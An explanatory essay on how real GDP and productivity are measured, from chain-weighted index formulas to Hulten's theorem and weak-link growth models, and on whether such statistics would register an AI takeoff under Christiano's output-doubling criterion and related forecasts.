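# GDP and abrupt technological change: would the national accounts register an AI takeoff?

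## How real GDP and productivity are calculated

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Real GDP is GDP with price changes removed, so it should change only when quantities do. It is the standard measure of economic growth and the starting point for most productivity statistics. Some AI forecasters also date an AI takeoff, a rapid transition to AI that transforms the economy, by asking how soon real GDP will double.

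Real GDP usually moves smoothly, even when a single industry is changing fast. Between 1996 and 1998, the real output of computers in the United States grew about 60 percent a year, a pace that would multiply output a hundredfold in ten years. Real GDP grew 3.8 percent a year, and Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that it would have grown 3.2 percent with computers left out. (NIPA stands for the national income and product accounts, the official tables that contain US GDP.) Computers therefore added 0.6 of a percentage point to annual growth, and most of the gap between that figure and 60 percent comes from the arithmetic used to calculate real GDP.

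### From spending to quantities

The calculation starts with nominal GDP, the value of all final goods and services produced in a country over a period, at the prices people actually paid. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. If a miller sells flour to a baker for 1 dollar and the baker sells a loaf to a household for 3, GDP rises by 3 dollars, not 4, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. The flour is an intermediate input, a good that one firm buys and uses up in making another. Adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus its intermediate inputs, also gives 3 dollars, with 1 from the miller (assuming the miller grew the wheat) and 2 from the baker. To calculate real value added, statisticians remove price changes from sales and inputs separately, then subtract inputs from sales. This is the "double deflation" method in the UN's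 *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international standard for national accounts.

Anyone with enough receipts could in principle observe nominal GDP, but not real GDP. In a note printed in Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, the economist Jack Triplett calls real GDP an "analytic concept", because one can count apples and count oranges, but there is no count of "fruit". To combine them, someone has to choose how many oranges an apple is worth. The natural choice is to use their prices, but then someone also has to choose which year's prices to use.

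Nominal spending on a single product is easy to convert to real spending. Statisticians divide it by a price index, called the deflator. In an example from *Estimating Methods* (2023), the handbook of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, spending on a component is $14 and its price index is 112, compared with 100 in the reference year. Real spending is therefore $14 divided by 1.12, or $12.50.

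Product improvements also enter real GDP through the price index. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, a quality-adjusted price index falls by half, and deflated output per machine doubles. A hundredfold improvement therefore enters real GDP as a hundredfold increase in quantity, provided the price index reflects it. BEA adopted quality-adjusted prices for computers in the mid-1980s, using the hedonic method, which estimates statistically how a product's price depends on its characteristics.

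### Productivity

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If output grows 3 percent in a year and hours grow 1 percent, labour productivity has grown about 2 percent. Better technology can raise labour productivity, but so can more machinery per worker, better management or a more skilled workforce, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) notes in its handbook.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to separate out the part that more inputs do not explain. BLS calculates its growth by subtracting the growth of labour and of capital, each weighted by its share of total cost:

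$$\Delta \ln A = \Delta \ln Y - s_L\,\Delta \ln L - s_K\,\Delta \ln K$$

Here A is TFP, Y is real output, L is labour, K is capital, and the two s terms are the cost shares. In the same economy, output rises 3 percent and hours rise 1 percent. If capital grows 4 percent, and labour accounts for 70 percent of costs and capital for 30 percent, input growth contributes 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9 percentage points of output growth. TFP growth is the remaining 1.1 points.

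TFP is a residual, so errors in measuring an industry's outputs or inputs end up in its TFP growth, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes. Neither productivity measure is an independent check on GDP, because BLS takes its output series for the business sector from BEA. The way the GDP formula treats a jump in one industry therefore carries over to measured productivity.

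### Weighting the goods together

If prices and quantities changed continuously and statisticians could follow them continuously, real growth would be a weighted sum,

$$g = \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

where g_i is the growth in the quantity of good i and s_i is its expenditure share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the simplest case: when a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to the total. Run backwards on the figures for 1996 to 1998, the formula puts computers at about 1 percent of spending, which is how 60 percent growth came to be worth 0.6 of a point.

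In practice the data arrive by the quarter or the year, and expenditure shares and prices at the end of a period differ from those at the start. The statistician has to pick, and each choice has a name. Write p and q for the price and quantity of each good, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, and sum over all goods:

$$L = \frac{\sum p_0 q_1}{\sum p_0 q_0} \qquad P = \frac{\sum p_1 q_1}{\sum p_1 q_0} \qquad F = \sqrt{L \times P}$$

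The Laspeyres index (L) values both periods' quantities at the old prices, and the Paasche index (P) values them at the new prices. The Fisher index (F), which the economist Irving Fisher popularised in 1922, is the geometric mean of the two.

BEA illustrates all three indexes with fruit. In year 1 people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents, for 5 dollars in all. In year 2 they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents, for 9 dollars. At year 1 prices the second basket would have cost 6 dollars, so the Laspeyres index shows growth of 20 percent. At year 2 prices the first basket would have cost 8.50 dollars, so the Paasche index shows 6 percent. The Fisher index shows 12.7 percent, and the prices and quantities alone don't determine which of the three figures is correct.

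The Laspeyres index is usually higher than the Paasche index because buyers shift towards goods that have become relatively cheap. The goods whose quantities grow most therefore tend to be those whose prices have fallen most, and old prices give these goods more weight than new prices do. This effect matters a great deal for fast-improving technology. The UN chapter adds that the Paasche index can be higher where firms that set prices shift output towards goods that have become more expensive.

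### Why the United States dropped fixed weights in 1996

From around the Second World War until the mid-1990s, US statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which they updated from time to time. This did little harm while relative prices changed slowly, but it became a problem when computer prices collapsed.

Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, illustrates the problem with fixed prices using an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Consumers always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows 10 percent a year and orange output does not grow. At fixed first-year prices, measured growth starts at 5 percent, reaches about 7 percent after ten years and eventually approaches 10 percent. This happens because computers, still valued at their first-year price, come to make up nearly all of measured output, even though consumers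 still spend half their income on oranges.

The choice of base year had begun to affect the actual figures in this way. Whelan recalculated US growth for 1998 with different base years and got 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Each change of base year also revised past growth rates. When BEA moved the base from 1982 to 1987, average annual growth for 1982 to 1988 fell by 0.3 percentage points, according to Steindel's *Chain-weighting*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in December 1995 to explain the coming reform.

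Steindel also uses a hypothetical factory to show that valuing output at fixed base-year prices can give absurd results. The factory can switch instantly between making widgets and computers, at the same cost in labour and materials. In 1987 a computer sold for more than a widget, but by 1995 they sell for the same price. If the factory switches from widgets to computers in 1995, its output jumps when valued at 1987 prices, even though it is producing nothing more valuable than before.

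In January 1996 BEA switched to chain-weighting. It now computes growth between each pair of adjacent years with a Fisher index, using only those two years' prices, and multiplies the yearly results together to form a continuous series. For the computers-and-oranges economy, this gives steady growth of 5 percent a year, half the growth rate of computers, as long as the spending shares stay constant.

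Critics of the reform believed that high technology was setting off a growth spurt and that the new method would erase it from the figures. They also believed that BEA was fixing a technicality while inflation estimates for individual sectors were still too high, which made growth in those sectors look too low. Steindel answered that there was surprisingly little quantitative evidence of an aggregate spurt, and that simply moving the base year to 1992 would also have lowered measured recent growth. He seems right about the weights. A 37 percent growth rate for 1998 is not evidence of a boom when it depends on valuing that year's computers at 1970 prices. But the new weights did not address the critics' point about prices in individual sectors.

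Chaining can also raise measured growth, because fixed weights overstate growth after the base year and understate it before. Jones cites US manufacturing from 1977 to 1987, which grew 1.7 percent a year at fixed 1987 prices and 2.7 percent with chaining. Highfill and Samuels, writing at BEA thirty years later, count the switch to chaining among the changes that were critical for capturing the economy's shift towards information technology.

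One drawback of chaining is that the real components of GDP no longer sum to real GDP. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP for 1996 to 1998 makes it appear that the rest of the economy grew only 2.1 percent a year and that computers contributed 1.7 percentage points of growth. Whelan's calculation, which is done properly, puts the contribution of computers at 0.6 points.

Whelan (2001), *A Two-Sector Approach to Modeling U.S. NIPA Data*, models how chaining affects measured growth over decades. Output per hour grows 3.9 percent a year in the sector that makes durable goods, such as equipment and cars, and 1.8 percent in the sector that makes everything else. With fixed weights, aggregate growth in the model speeds up every year and approaches the growth rate of the faster sector. With chained weights, it stays at about 2.3 percent indefinitely, because durables become cheaper about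 as fast as they become more plentiful, so their share of spending never rises. The 2.3 percent matches the historical average because Whelan chose the model's parameters to fit it. But the stable share is also found in US data, where the fraction of business spending going to durable goods had shown no trend in fifty years. If the faster sector's share rose, chained growth would rise too.

### A hundredfold jump

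A chained index does not always flatten a jump in one product, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a good accounts for 2 percent of spending. Its quantity rises 100-fold and its price falls to one hundredth, while everything else stays the same. Spending on the good is unchanged, and so is nominal GDP.

Suppose first that all of this happens between one period and the next, and set total spending at 1 in both periods. At old prices, the new output is worth 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 = 2.98, so the Laspeyres index shows growth of 198 percent. At new prices, the old output would have been worth 0.02 ÷ 100 + 0.98 = 0.9802 and the new output is worth 1, so the Paasche index shows growth of 2 percent. The Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the two indexes, shows growth of 74 percent.

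Now let the same change arrive gradually, in equal proportional steps, and chain the steps together. In ten steps the quantity rises by a factor of about 1.58 each time and the price falls by the same factor. Total growth in real GDP is then:

| Number of steps | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +198% | +2% | +74% |
| 2 | +39% | +4% | +20% |
| 10 | +12% | +8% | +10% |

Every row has the same start and end. As the steps get smaller, all three indexes converge on 100 to the power 0.02, or growth of 9.6 percent, the same as the share-weighted formula gives in continuous time.

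Most of the 74 percent comes from the Laspeyres half of the formula, which values a hundred units at a price that hardly anyone would have paid for so many. Whelan makes this objection to fixed weights in general, noting that the extra computers of 1998 would have been enormously valuable at 1992 prices but would not have existed without the fall in prices. Fisher only partly avoids the problem when a single step is this large. The Törnqvist index, another respected formula, averages the two periods' expenditure shares and applies them to logarithmic growth rates. National accountants treat it as nearly interchangeable with Fisher, which it is for ordinary changes, but here it gives 9.6 percent even in one step.

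BEA calculates annual growth rates using weights from two adjacent years. If a hundredfold change happened entirely between one year and the next, it would enter the calculation as a single step, and real GDP would jump. Spread over ten years, the same change would add a little under 1 percent a year. That is significant compared with ordinary growth of 2 or 3 percent, but few people would call it a technological revolution. A good with a tenth of the expenditure share would add about a tenth as much. How abrupt a change looks in real GDP therefore depends on the size of the improvement, how much people spend on the product, and how many periods the change takes.

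Economists disagree about whether the smoothness that usually results is accurate. Some think it is, because a product that takes 2 percent of spending is a small part of the economy, and even a spectacular improvement in it changes the whole only a little. Others think it is partly an error, because price indexes miss much of the benefit of new and better products, which makes the quantities in the formula too low. The most radical explanation is that GDP measures something other than prosperity. Trammell regards missing goods and imperfect price data as "mere measurement issues", which better statistics could in principle fix, but argues that a "deep issue" would remain: when people differ in their tastes, or change how they divide their spending as they grow richer, real GDP can depend on the path an economy took as well as on where it ended up, and need not track prosperity at all.

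## The case for timing an AI takeoff by output growth

People who disagree about how fast an AI takeoff will be need an agreed way of timing it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The start and finish are unclear, though, because they depend on two vague terms, "human-level intelligence" and "superintelligence".

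In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed timing an AI takeoff by the growth of world output. His essay "Takeoff Speeds" called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles in size over a "complete" four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By the same logic, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. World output, or gross world product, is in effect the combined real GDP of all countries.

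Output that doubles in n years grows at an annual rate of 2^(1/n) − 1:

| Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of a debate between Christiano and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. That is just under 3 percent growth a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in modern economic history.

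The word "complete" matters because any four-year interval that includes a one-year doubling of output also shows a doubling, so the four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. A slow takeoff can still accelerate very rapidly. If annual growth runs 6, 12, 25, 50 and then 100 percent, the four years before the last one multiply output by 2.2, and the takeoff counts as slow. If it runs 3, 4, 11, 33 and then 100 percent, they multiply output by only 1.6, and the takeoff counts as fast.

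Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect on growth. Her colleague Tom Davidson gives the definition in the Open Philanthropy report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* as AI that drives world output to grow about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. At 20 percent, output doubles in 3.8 years, so an economy that stayed at Cotra's threshold would complete Christiano's four-year doubling. Cotra has also defined transformative AI as software that would drive such growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. By that definition, AI could be transformative before any growth statistic changed.

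### Why output?

Christiano called output growth a "good barometer" of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. The link is plausible, since an economy that can double its factories, energy supply and computing power in a few years can also equip an army. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek consider AI's capacity to raise growth a reasonable proxy for the harm it could do, and note that people on both sides of the argument about catastrophic AI use it this way.

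Governments also publish output figures, so checking a forecast does not require access to a company's unreleased models. Output is hard to fake on a large scale. A developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but doubling the world economy means producing goods and services that somebody buys.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because he thought weaker AI would come before stronger AI and would already be very useful. Before anyone builds AI that makes output grow 100 percent a year, someone should be able to build AI that makes it grow 50 percent a year, and he expected years to separate the two. The profit motive also makes a slow takeoff more likely. If a company can raise funds to build AI that would transform the world, a competitor could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, built something slightly worse and made enormous profits from it.

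The order of the doublings matters for policy because in a slow takeoff, governments would see the economy transforming before AI reached its most dangerous level, and researchers could test safety methods on the weaker systems. In a fast takeoff, the methods would have to be ready before anyone could test them on similar systems.

The best-known counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains broadly similar to ours but have had almost none of our impact, so a "slightly worse" human was far less useful. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. That is a good reason to expect developers to take any easy improvement as soon as they find it, but it doesn't show that every improvement they find will be small.

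*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Christiano's side with a graph of British GDP, in which the Industrial Revolution appears as part of a smooth exponential curve. The graph is weak evidence that the technology itself advanced smoothly, because GDP can stay smooth while single industries change abruptly, as happened with computers in the 1990s.

### Historical precedents

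Christiano's test compares one doubling time with another four times as long, so it works as well for an economy that doubles in a thousand years as for one that doubles in a single year. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, searches history for takeoffs that were "fast" in this sense. It uses Wikipedia's estimates of gross world product, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong's 1998 dataset, which goes back to one million BC. At each date, AI Impacts checked how long output had taken to double, and whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long.

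It found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. The data for this period are sparse. At the growth rate just before it, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The earlier exception coincides with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC. A third case nearly qualifies, because output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. It technically fails because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

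The Industrial Revolution is not one of the exceptions. World growth accelerated greatly, but slower doublings always came before faster ones, as Christiano expects with AI. Agriculture does appear to be an exception, and it is one of the few past changes comparable in size to what AI forecasters have in mind. Both exceptions are tentative, because nobody kept accounts in 4000 BC and AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. The study's corresponding author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since argued that AI could determine humanity's future before it affects GDP at all.

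### If AI output triples every year

The online essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argued that AI could improve gradually and still barely affect GDP until it was about to become transformative. Christiano replied with a simple calculation. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, meaning that AI can take over any task and that AI and workers don't make each other more productive. Total output is then AI output plus human output. The calculation also assumes that AI output triples every year.

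When AI and human output are equal, at 1 unit each, the total is 2 units. A year later, AI output has tripled and the total is 1 + 3 = 4, so this is about when output first doubles in a year. The table shows the years around that point, assuming that human output is 100 in year 0 and grows 3 percent a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.1 | 4% |
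| −3 | 91.5 | 3.7 | 95.2 | 6% |
| −2 | 94.3 | 11.1 | 105.4 | 11% |
| −1 | 97.1 | 33.3 | 130.4 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because output more than doubles between year −4 and year 0, from 90 to 200, before it first doubles in a single year. It would not feel slow, because growth first passes 10 percent in year −2, only three years before the year in which output doubles.

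The result is also sensitive to small changes in the assumed growth rates. If human output did not grow, the total would rise from 101.2 to 200 over the four years, just short of a doubling. With 3 percent human growth, the takeoff becomes fast once AI output grows by a factor of more than about 3.2 a year. Total output then doubles in a single year while AI is still a smaller share of the economy, and the preceding years have added too little growth to complete a four-year doubling first.

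Christiano thought that AI's economic output was already growing faster than threefold a year when he wrote the reply. Recent revenue growth is consistent with this. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold in 2025 and Anthropic's about ninefold, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. But the calculation depends on how fast AI output grows as it approaches human output. Anthropic was reportedly nearing annualised revenue of 45 billion dollars in May 2026, while world output is on the order of 100 trillion dollars, about two thousand times as much.

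Christiano expected several things to make the real takeoff slower than the one in the model. The most important is that people and AI systems working together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, so AI starts to raise output earlier. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that one form of this complementarity, in which AI handles short tasks and people handle long ones, would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. He also expected the need for computer chips and large experiments to limit AI research even when AI labour was plentiful, and investment in AI to grow more slowly once it was already very large.

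Other factors would make the takeoff faster. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it was doing the work of billions. The value of adding more AI systems could also rise as they became more capable, so that their economic output accelerated just before the takeoff.

### Robots that build robots

A second calculation explains why growth might reach these rates at all. Trammell imagines an economy with K robots that can produce everything, including more robots. Each robot produces enough in a year to build A new ones, so total output, measured in robots, is AK. If people save a fraction s of output and invest it in more robots, the robot population grows by sAK a year, and

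$$g = \frac{sAK}{K} = sA$$

Growth equals the saving rate, s, times robot productivity, A. If each robot can build one robot a year and people save 20 percent of output, the economy grows 20 percent a year without any improvement in technology. If robots wear out at a rate d, growth falls to sA − d. Better robots raise A, so growth accelerates.

In an ordinary economy, a shortage of workers limits how much adding machines can raise output. When the machines are also the workers, that limit disappears. Trammell argues that the ceiling on A is very high, because some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and machines could probably do better.

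The argument holds only if robots can do literally everything, the saving rate does not collapse, and there are enough natural resources. People must also share the same tastes and keep dividing their spending in the same proportions as they grow richer. Otherwise they might shift their spending towards goods that robots multiply slowly, and real GDP growth could be much lower. Trammell finds the argument powerful but gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Trammell's median forecast is that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate, which means only about even odds that it will ever exceed roughly what Cotra's definition requires.

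The formula also doesn't show whether output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. If the saving rate is constant and robots don't wear out, productivity, A, must rise fourfold to cut the doubling time from four years to one. The takeoff is slow if robots stay at the lower productivity for four years, and fast if designers quadruple it within months. The robots argument is a reason to expect explosive growth eventually, but the case for a gradual approach has to rest on Christiano's argument about weaker AI.

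### What growth models add

Trammell and Korinek show that machines can drive growth by themselves without being perfect substitutes for people. They can do so if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily producers replace one with the other, rises above one. It is currently no higher than one, so a shortage of labour still limits what extra machines can do.

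Natural resources need not prevent this. If technology improves 1 percent a year and population is constant, steady growth in the standard model is 1 percent divided by one minus capital's share of output. With a capital share of 33 percent, close to today's, growth is 1.5 percent. If machines replace all labour and natural resources keep a 5 percent share, capital's share is 95 percent and growth is 20 percent. Trammell and Korinek put the actual resource share below 5 percent and don't expect a harder resource limit to bind soon.

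In their summary of long-run scenarios, growth rises in every case where AI automates production but not research. The effects are less certain if AI automates only research, or if it automates both but scarce natural resources come to limit output. Growth could explode if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but it could also rise only modestly or, in some models, not at all. They add that conventional economic data should give little advance warning if rapid automation of research starts the takeoff. So growth is a better indicator of AI that does most of the world's work than of AI that is rapidly improving itself inside a few companies.

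Some forecasts would fit one definition but not the other. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth rises about tenfold, to 18 percent a year. That is roughly transformative by Cotra's definition. But at 18 percent, output takes 4.2 years to double, so if growth stayed there, the takeoff would never count as either slow or fast under Christiano's test.

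### How the criterion has fared since 2018

Christiano has become less confident that the takeoff will be slow by his own test. He put the chance of a fast one at 30 percent in 2018 and about a third in 2022, then raised it to 40 or 50 percent in the later reply to the online essay. He still thought a sudden leap unlikely, giving it less than 10 percent. He put nearly all the rest of the probability on takeoffs close to the boundary between slow and fast, where a small change in the growth rate would move a takeoff from one category to the other.

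He also conceded that the answer may depend on the accounting. The takeoff would probably be fast on some reasonable measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how much value is given to AI research compared with other intellectual work. The measure he thought most charitable to his original claim, which no statistical office publishes, was the present value that "alien accountants" would assign to everything on Earth.

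People still use the original test. In recent online debates, when some say that takeoff has begun because AI is already speeding up programming and mathematics, others cite Christiano's definition and reply that world output has not yet doubled in four years.

In August 2026, Trammell wrote that economists and AI forecasters still very often treat real GDP as a measure of how far the economy and technology have advanced. Trammell thinks this is a mistake, but tentatively suggests that if people's spending roughly follows their attention, GDP growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world will seem to be changing.

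## The case that a smooth aggregate is accurate

Christiano's test depends on a jump in AI's abilities causing a jump in world output. Many economists doubt that it would, and they think a smooth GDP series would accurately reflect output.

Those who think the smooth aggregate is accurate can point to US history. Income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article on this record by Charles Jones, the economist behind the computers-and-oranges example. Jones points out that a desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. None of these inventions visibly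 raised growth, though they may have kept it from falling below 2 percent.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved the result behind most of this thinking. Suppose one producer becomes slightly more efficient, making more from the same inputs. Total output then rises by the efficiency gain times the producer's sales relative to GDP:

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \lambda_i\,\Delta \ln A_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\text{sales of } i}{\text{GDP}}$$

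Here Y is real output, A is the producer's efficiency, and economists call λ the Domar weight.

These weights include sales to other firms, unlike the expenditure shares used to calculate real GDP, so they add up to more than one. The miller sells 1 dollar of flour and the baker sells a 3-dollar loaf, so the miller's weight is one third and the baker's is one. If both become 1 percent more efficient, output rises 1.33 percent, because the baker gets more flour and also makes more bread from it.

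Surprisingly, nothing else matters, such as how long the supply chains are or how easily buyers can find a substitute. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, traces this to perfect competition. When every buyer faces the same price for a good, an extra unit is worth the same to all of them, so moving a little of it from one buyer to another gains nothing. Therefore, only the direct effect of a small change matters.

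The theorem can miss gains because real markets are not perfectly competitive. Baqaee and coauthors attribute around half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018 to firms gaining and losing suppliers, an effect that would be zero if the theorem held exactly. A new AI supplier could therefore be worth more to its customers than its sales suggest.

### Electricity and Walmart

Hulten's theorem applies only to small changes. Electricity production and Walmart each have sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so they are equally important under the theorem. But losing most of the country's electricity would do more damage than losing most of Walmart. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, use this comparison to introduce their extension of the theorem to large changes.

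Baqaee and Farhi's main idea is that an input's weight, meaning spending on it as a share of GDP, can change when the input becomes scarce. When oil became scarce in the 1970s, buyers could not easily do without it, so they spent more on it. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi put the cumulative shortfall in oil production at 13 percent. Using the 1972 weight, that shortfall reduced world output by 0.23 percent, compared with 0.61 percent using the average of the 1972 and 1979 weights, 4.7 percent.

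The same mechanism also dampens gains. When an essential input becomes abundant, buyers don't need much more of it, so its price collapses and its share of spending shrinks. Each further improvement then adds less to output. In the US model that Baqaee and Farhi fit to industry data, large negative shocks reduce output by more than Hulten's theorem predicts, and large positive shocks raise it by less.

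This pattern holds between sectors, where products tend to complement each other. Between firms in the same sector, products are usually substitutes, so a breakthrough at one firm is worth more than the firm's initial sales imply because customers switch to it.

### One sector, three elasticities

A worked example shows how much depends on substitution. Suppose a sector takes 5 percent of spending, and its unit cost falls tenfold and then a thousandfold. Workers and machines can move freely between sectors, nothing else improves, and the elasticity of substitution between this sector's product and everything else is a constant, σ. The price index for the whole economy changes by

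$$\frac{P_1}{P_0} = \left(1 - s + s\,c^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where s is the sector's initial share of spending and c is its new unit cost as a fraction of the old. Total income in money stays the same, so real output rises by the factor P₀/P₁. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes P₁/P₀ = c^s.)

For a tenfold fall and an elasticity of 0.5, the bracket is 0.95 + 0.05 × √0.1, or 0.966. Squaring it gives a price index of 0.933. The reciprocal is 1.072, so output rises by 7.2 percent.

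| Elasticity | Output after a tenfold fall in cost | Output after a thousandfold fall | Upper limit | Sector's final share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +7.2% | +10.4% | +10.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | +12% | +41% | none | 5% |
| 2 | +45% | about fiftyfold | none | 98% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the second improvement, though hundredfold, adds only about 3 percent to output. Making the product free would add almost nothing more. With an elasticity of 2, the cheap product comes to dominate the economy, so the economy's growth comes to match the product's rate of improvement.

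If statisticians updated a chain-weighted index in small enough steps, it would record every figure in the table correctly. The elasticity, not the accounting, therefore determines whether a huge improvement in AI should produce a small rise in real GDP or an enormous one.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described in 1967 what an elasticity below one does over decades. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1950, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Barbers' wages still have to keep up with factory wages, or few people would become barbers, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying them anyway, a rising share of spending goes to activities whose productivity grows slowly, and those activities increasingly determine the growth rate of the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

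Total factor productivity in the United States grew 68 percent between 1948 and 2014. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that it would have grown about 87 percent if each industry had kept its 1948 weight while improving just as it did. Part of the difference may come from people wanting more services as they grow richer, whatever the prices, and the calculation doesn't separate this from the effect of changing prices.

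Baumol's cost disease is not universal. Whelan found that durable goods kept a stable share of spending, as they would with an elasticity of about one. But Aghion, Jones and Jones make Baumol's insight a central theme of their analysis of AI. They argue that things that are essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however good people become at everything else.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

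Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to "weak links", the production steps that hold back all the others. The idea goes back to a model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well its other parts worked.

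Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Production requires a fixed list of tasks. People and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others.

They apply the model to six sets of US data:

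- the private business sector, 1950 to 2023
- agriculture, 1950 to 2021
- computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail trade, and publishing (which includes software), 1987 to 2017

No statistical agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. This "heroic measurement", as they call it, implies that machines take over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks across private business each year.

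Combined with the productivity data, this rate implies that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Most growth has come from automating more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. The finding depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the automation rate were half as high, the machines' minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

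#### Setting the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, for two reasons. First, studies of substitution between capital and labour nearly always find an elasticity below one. A review of many studies favours 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Second, the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because the capital and labour estimates also reflect firms switching a task from people to machines.

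The second reason is that computers' share of total income fell even as computing power grew very rapidly. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. The model predicts a falling share when the elasticity is below one.

But the share fell far too little to imply an elasticity of 0.3 by itself. If computing became a hundred times cheaper over that time, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut its share from 4.3 to about 0.2 percent. The actual fall corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.9. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because computers kept taking on new tasks and earning income from them. A forecast of the effect of cheaper AI that uses an elasticity for a fixed list of automated tasks will therefore understate the gains unless it adds new uses separately, as the full model does.

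#### Free software and free thinking

Before running the full model, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines did some set of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Infinite software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. Assuming cognitive work accounts for half of labour income and a third of GDP, an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by about 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3.

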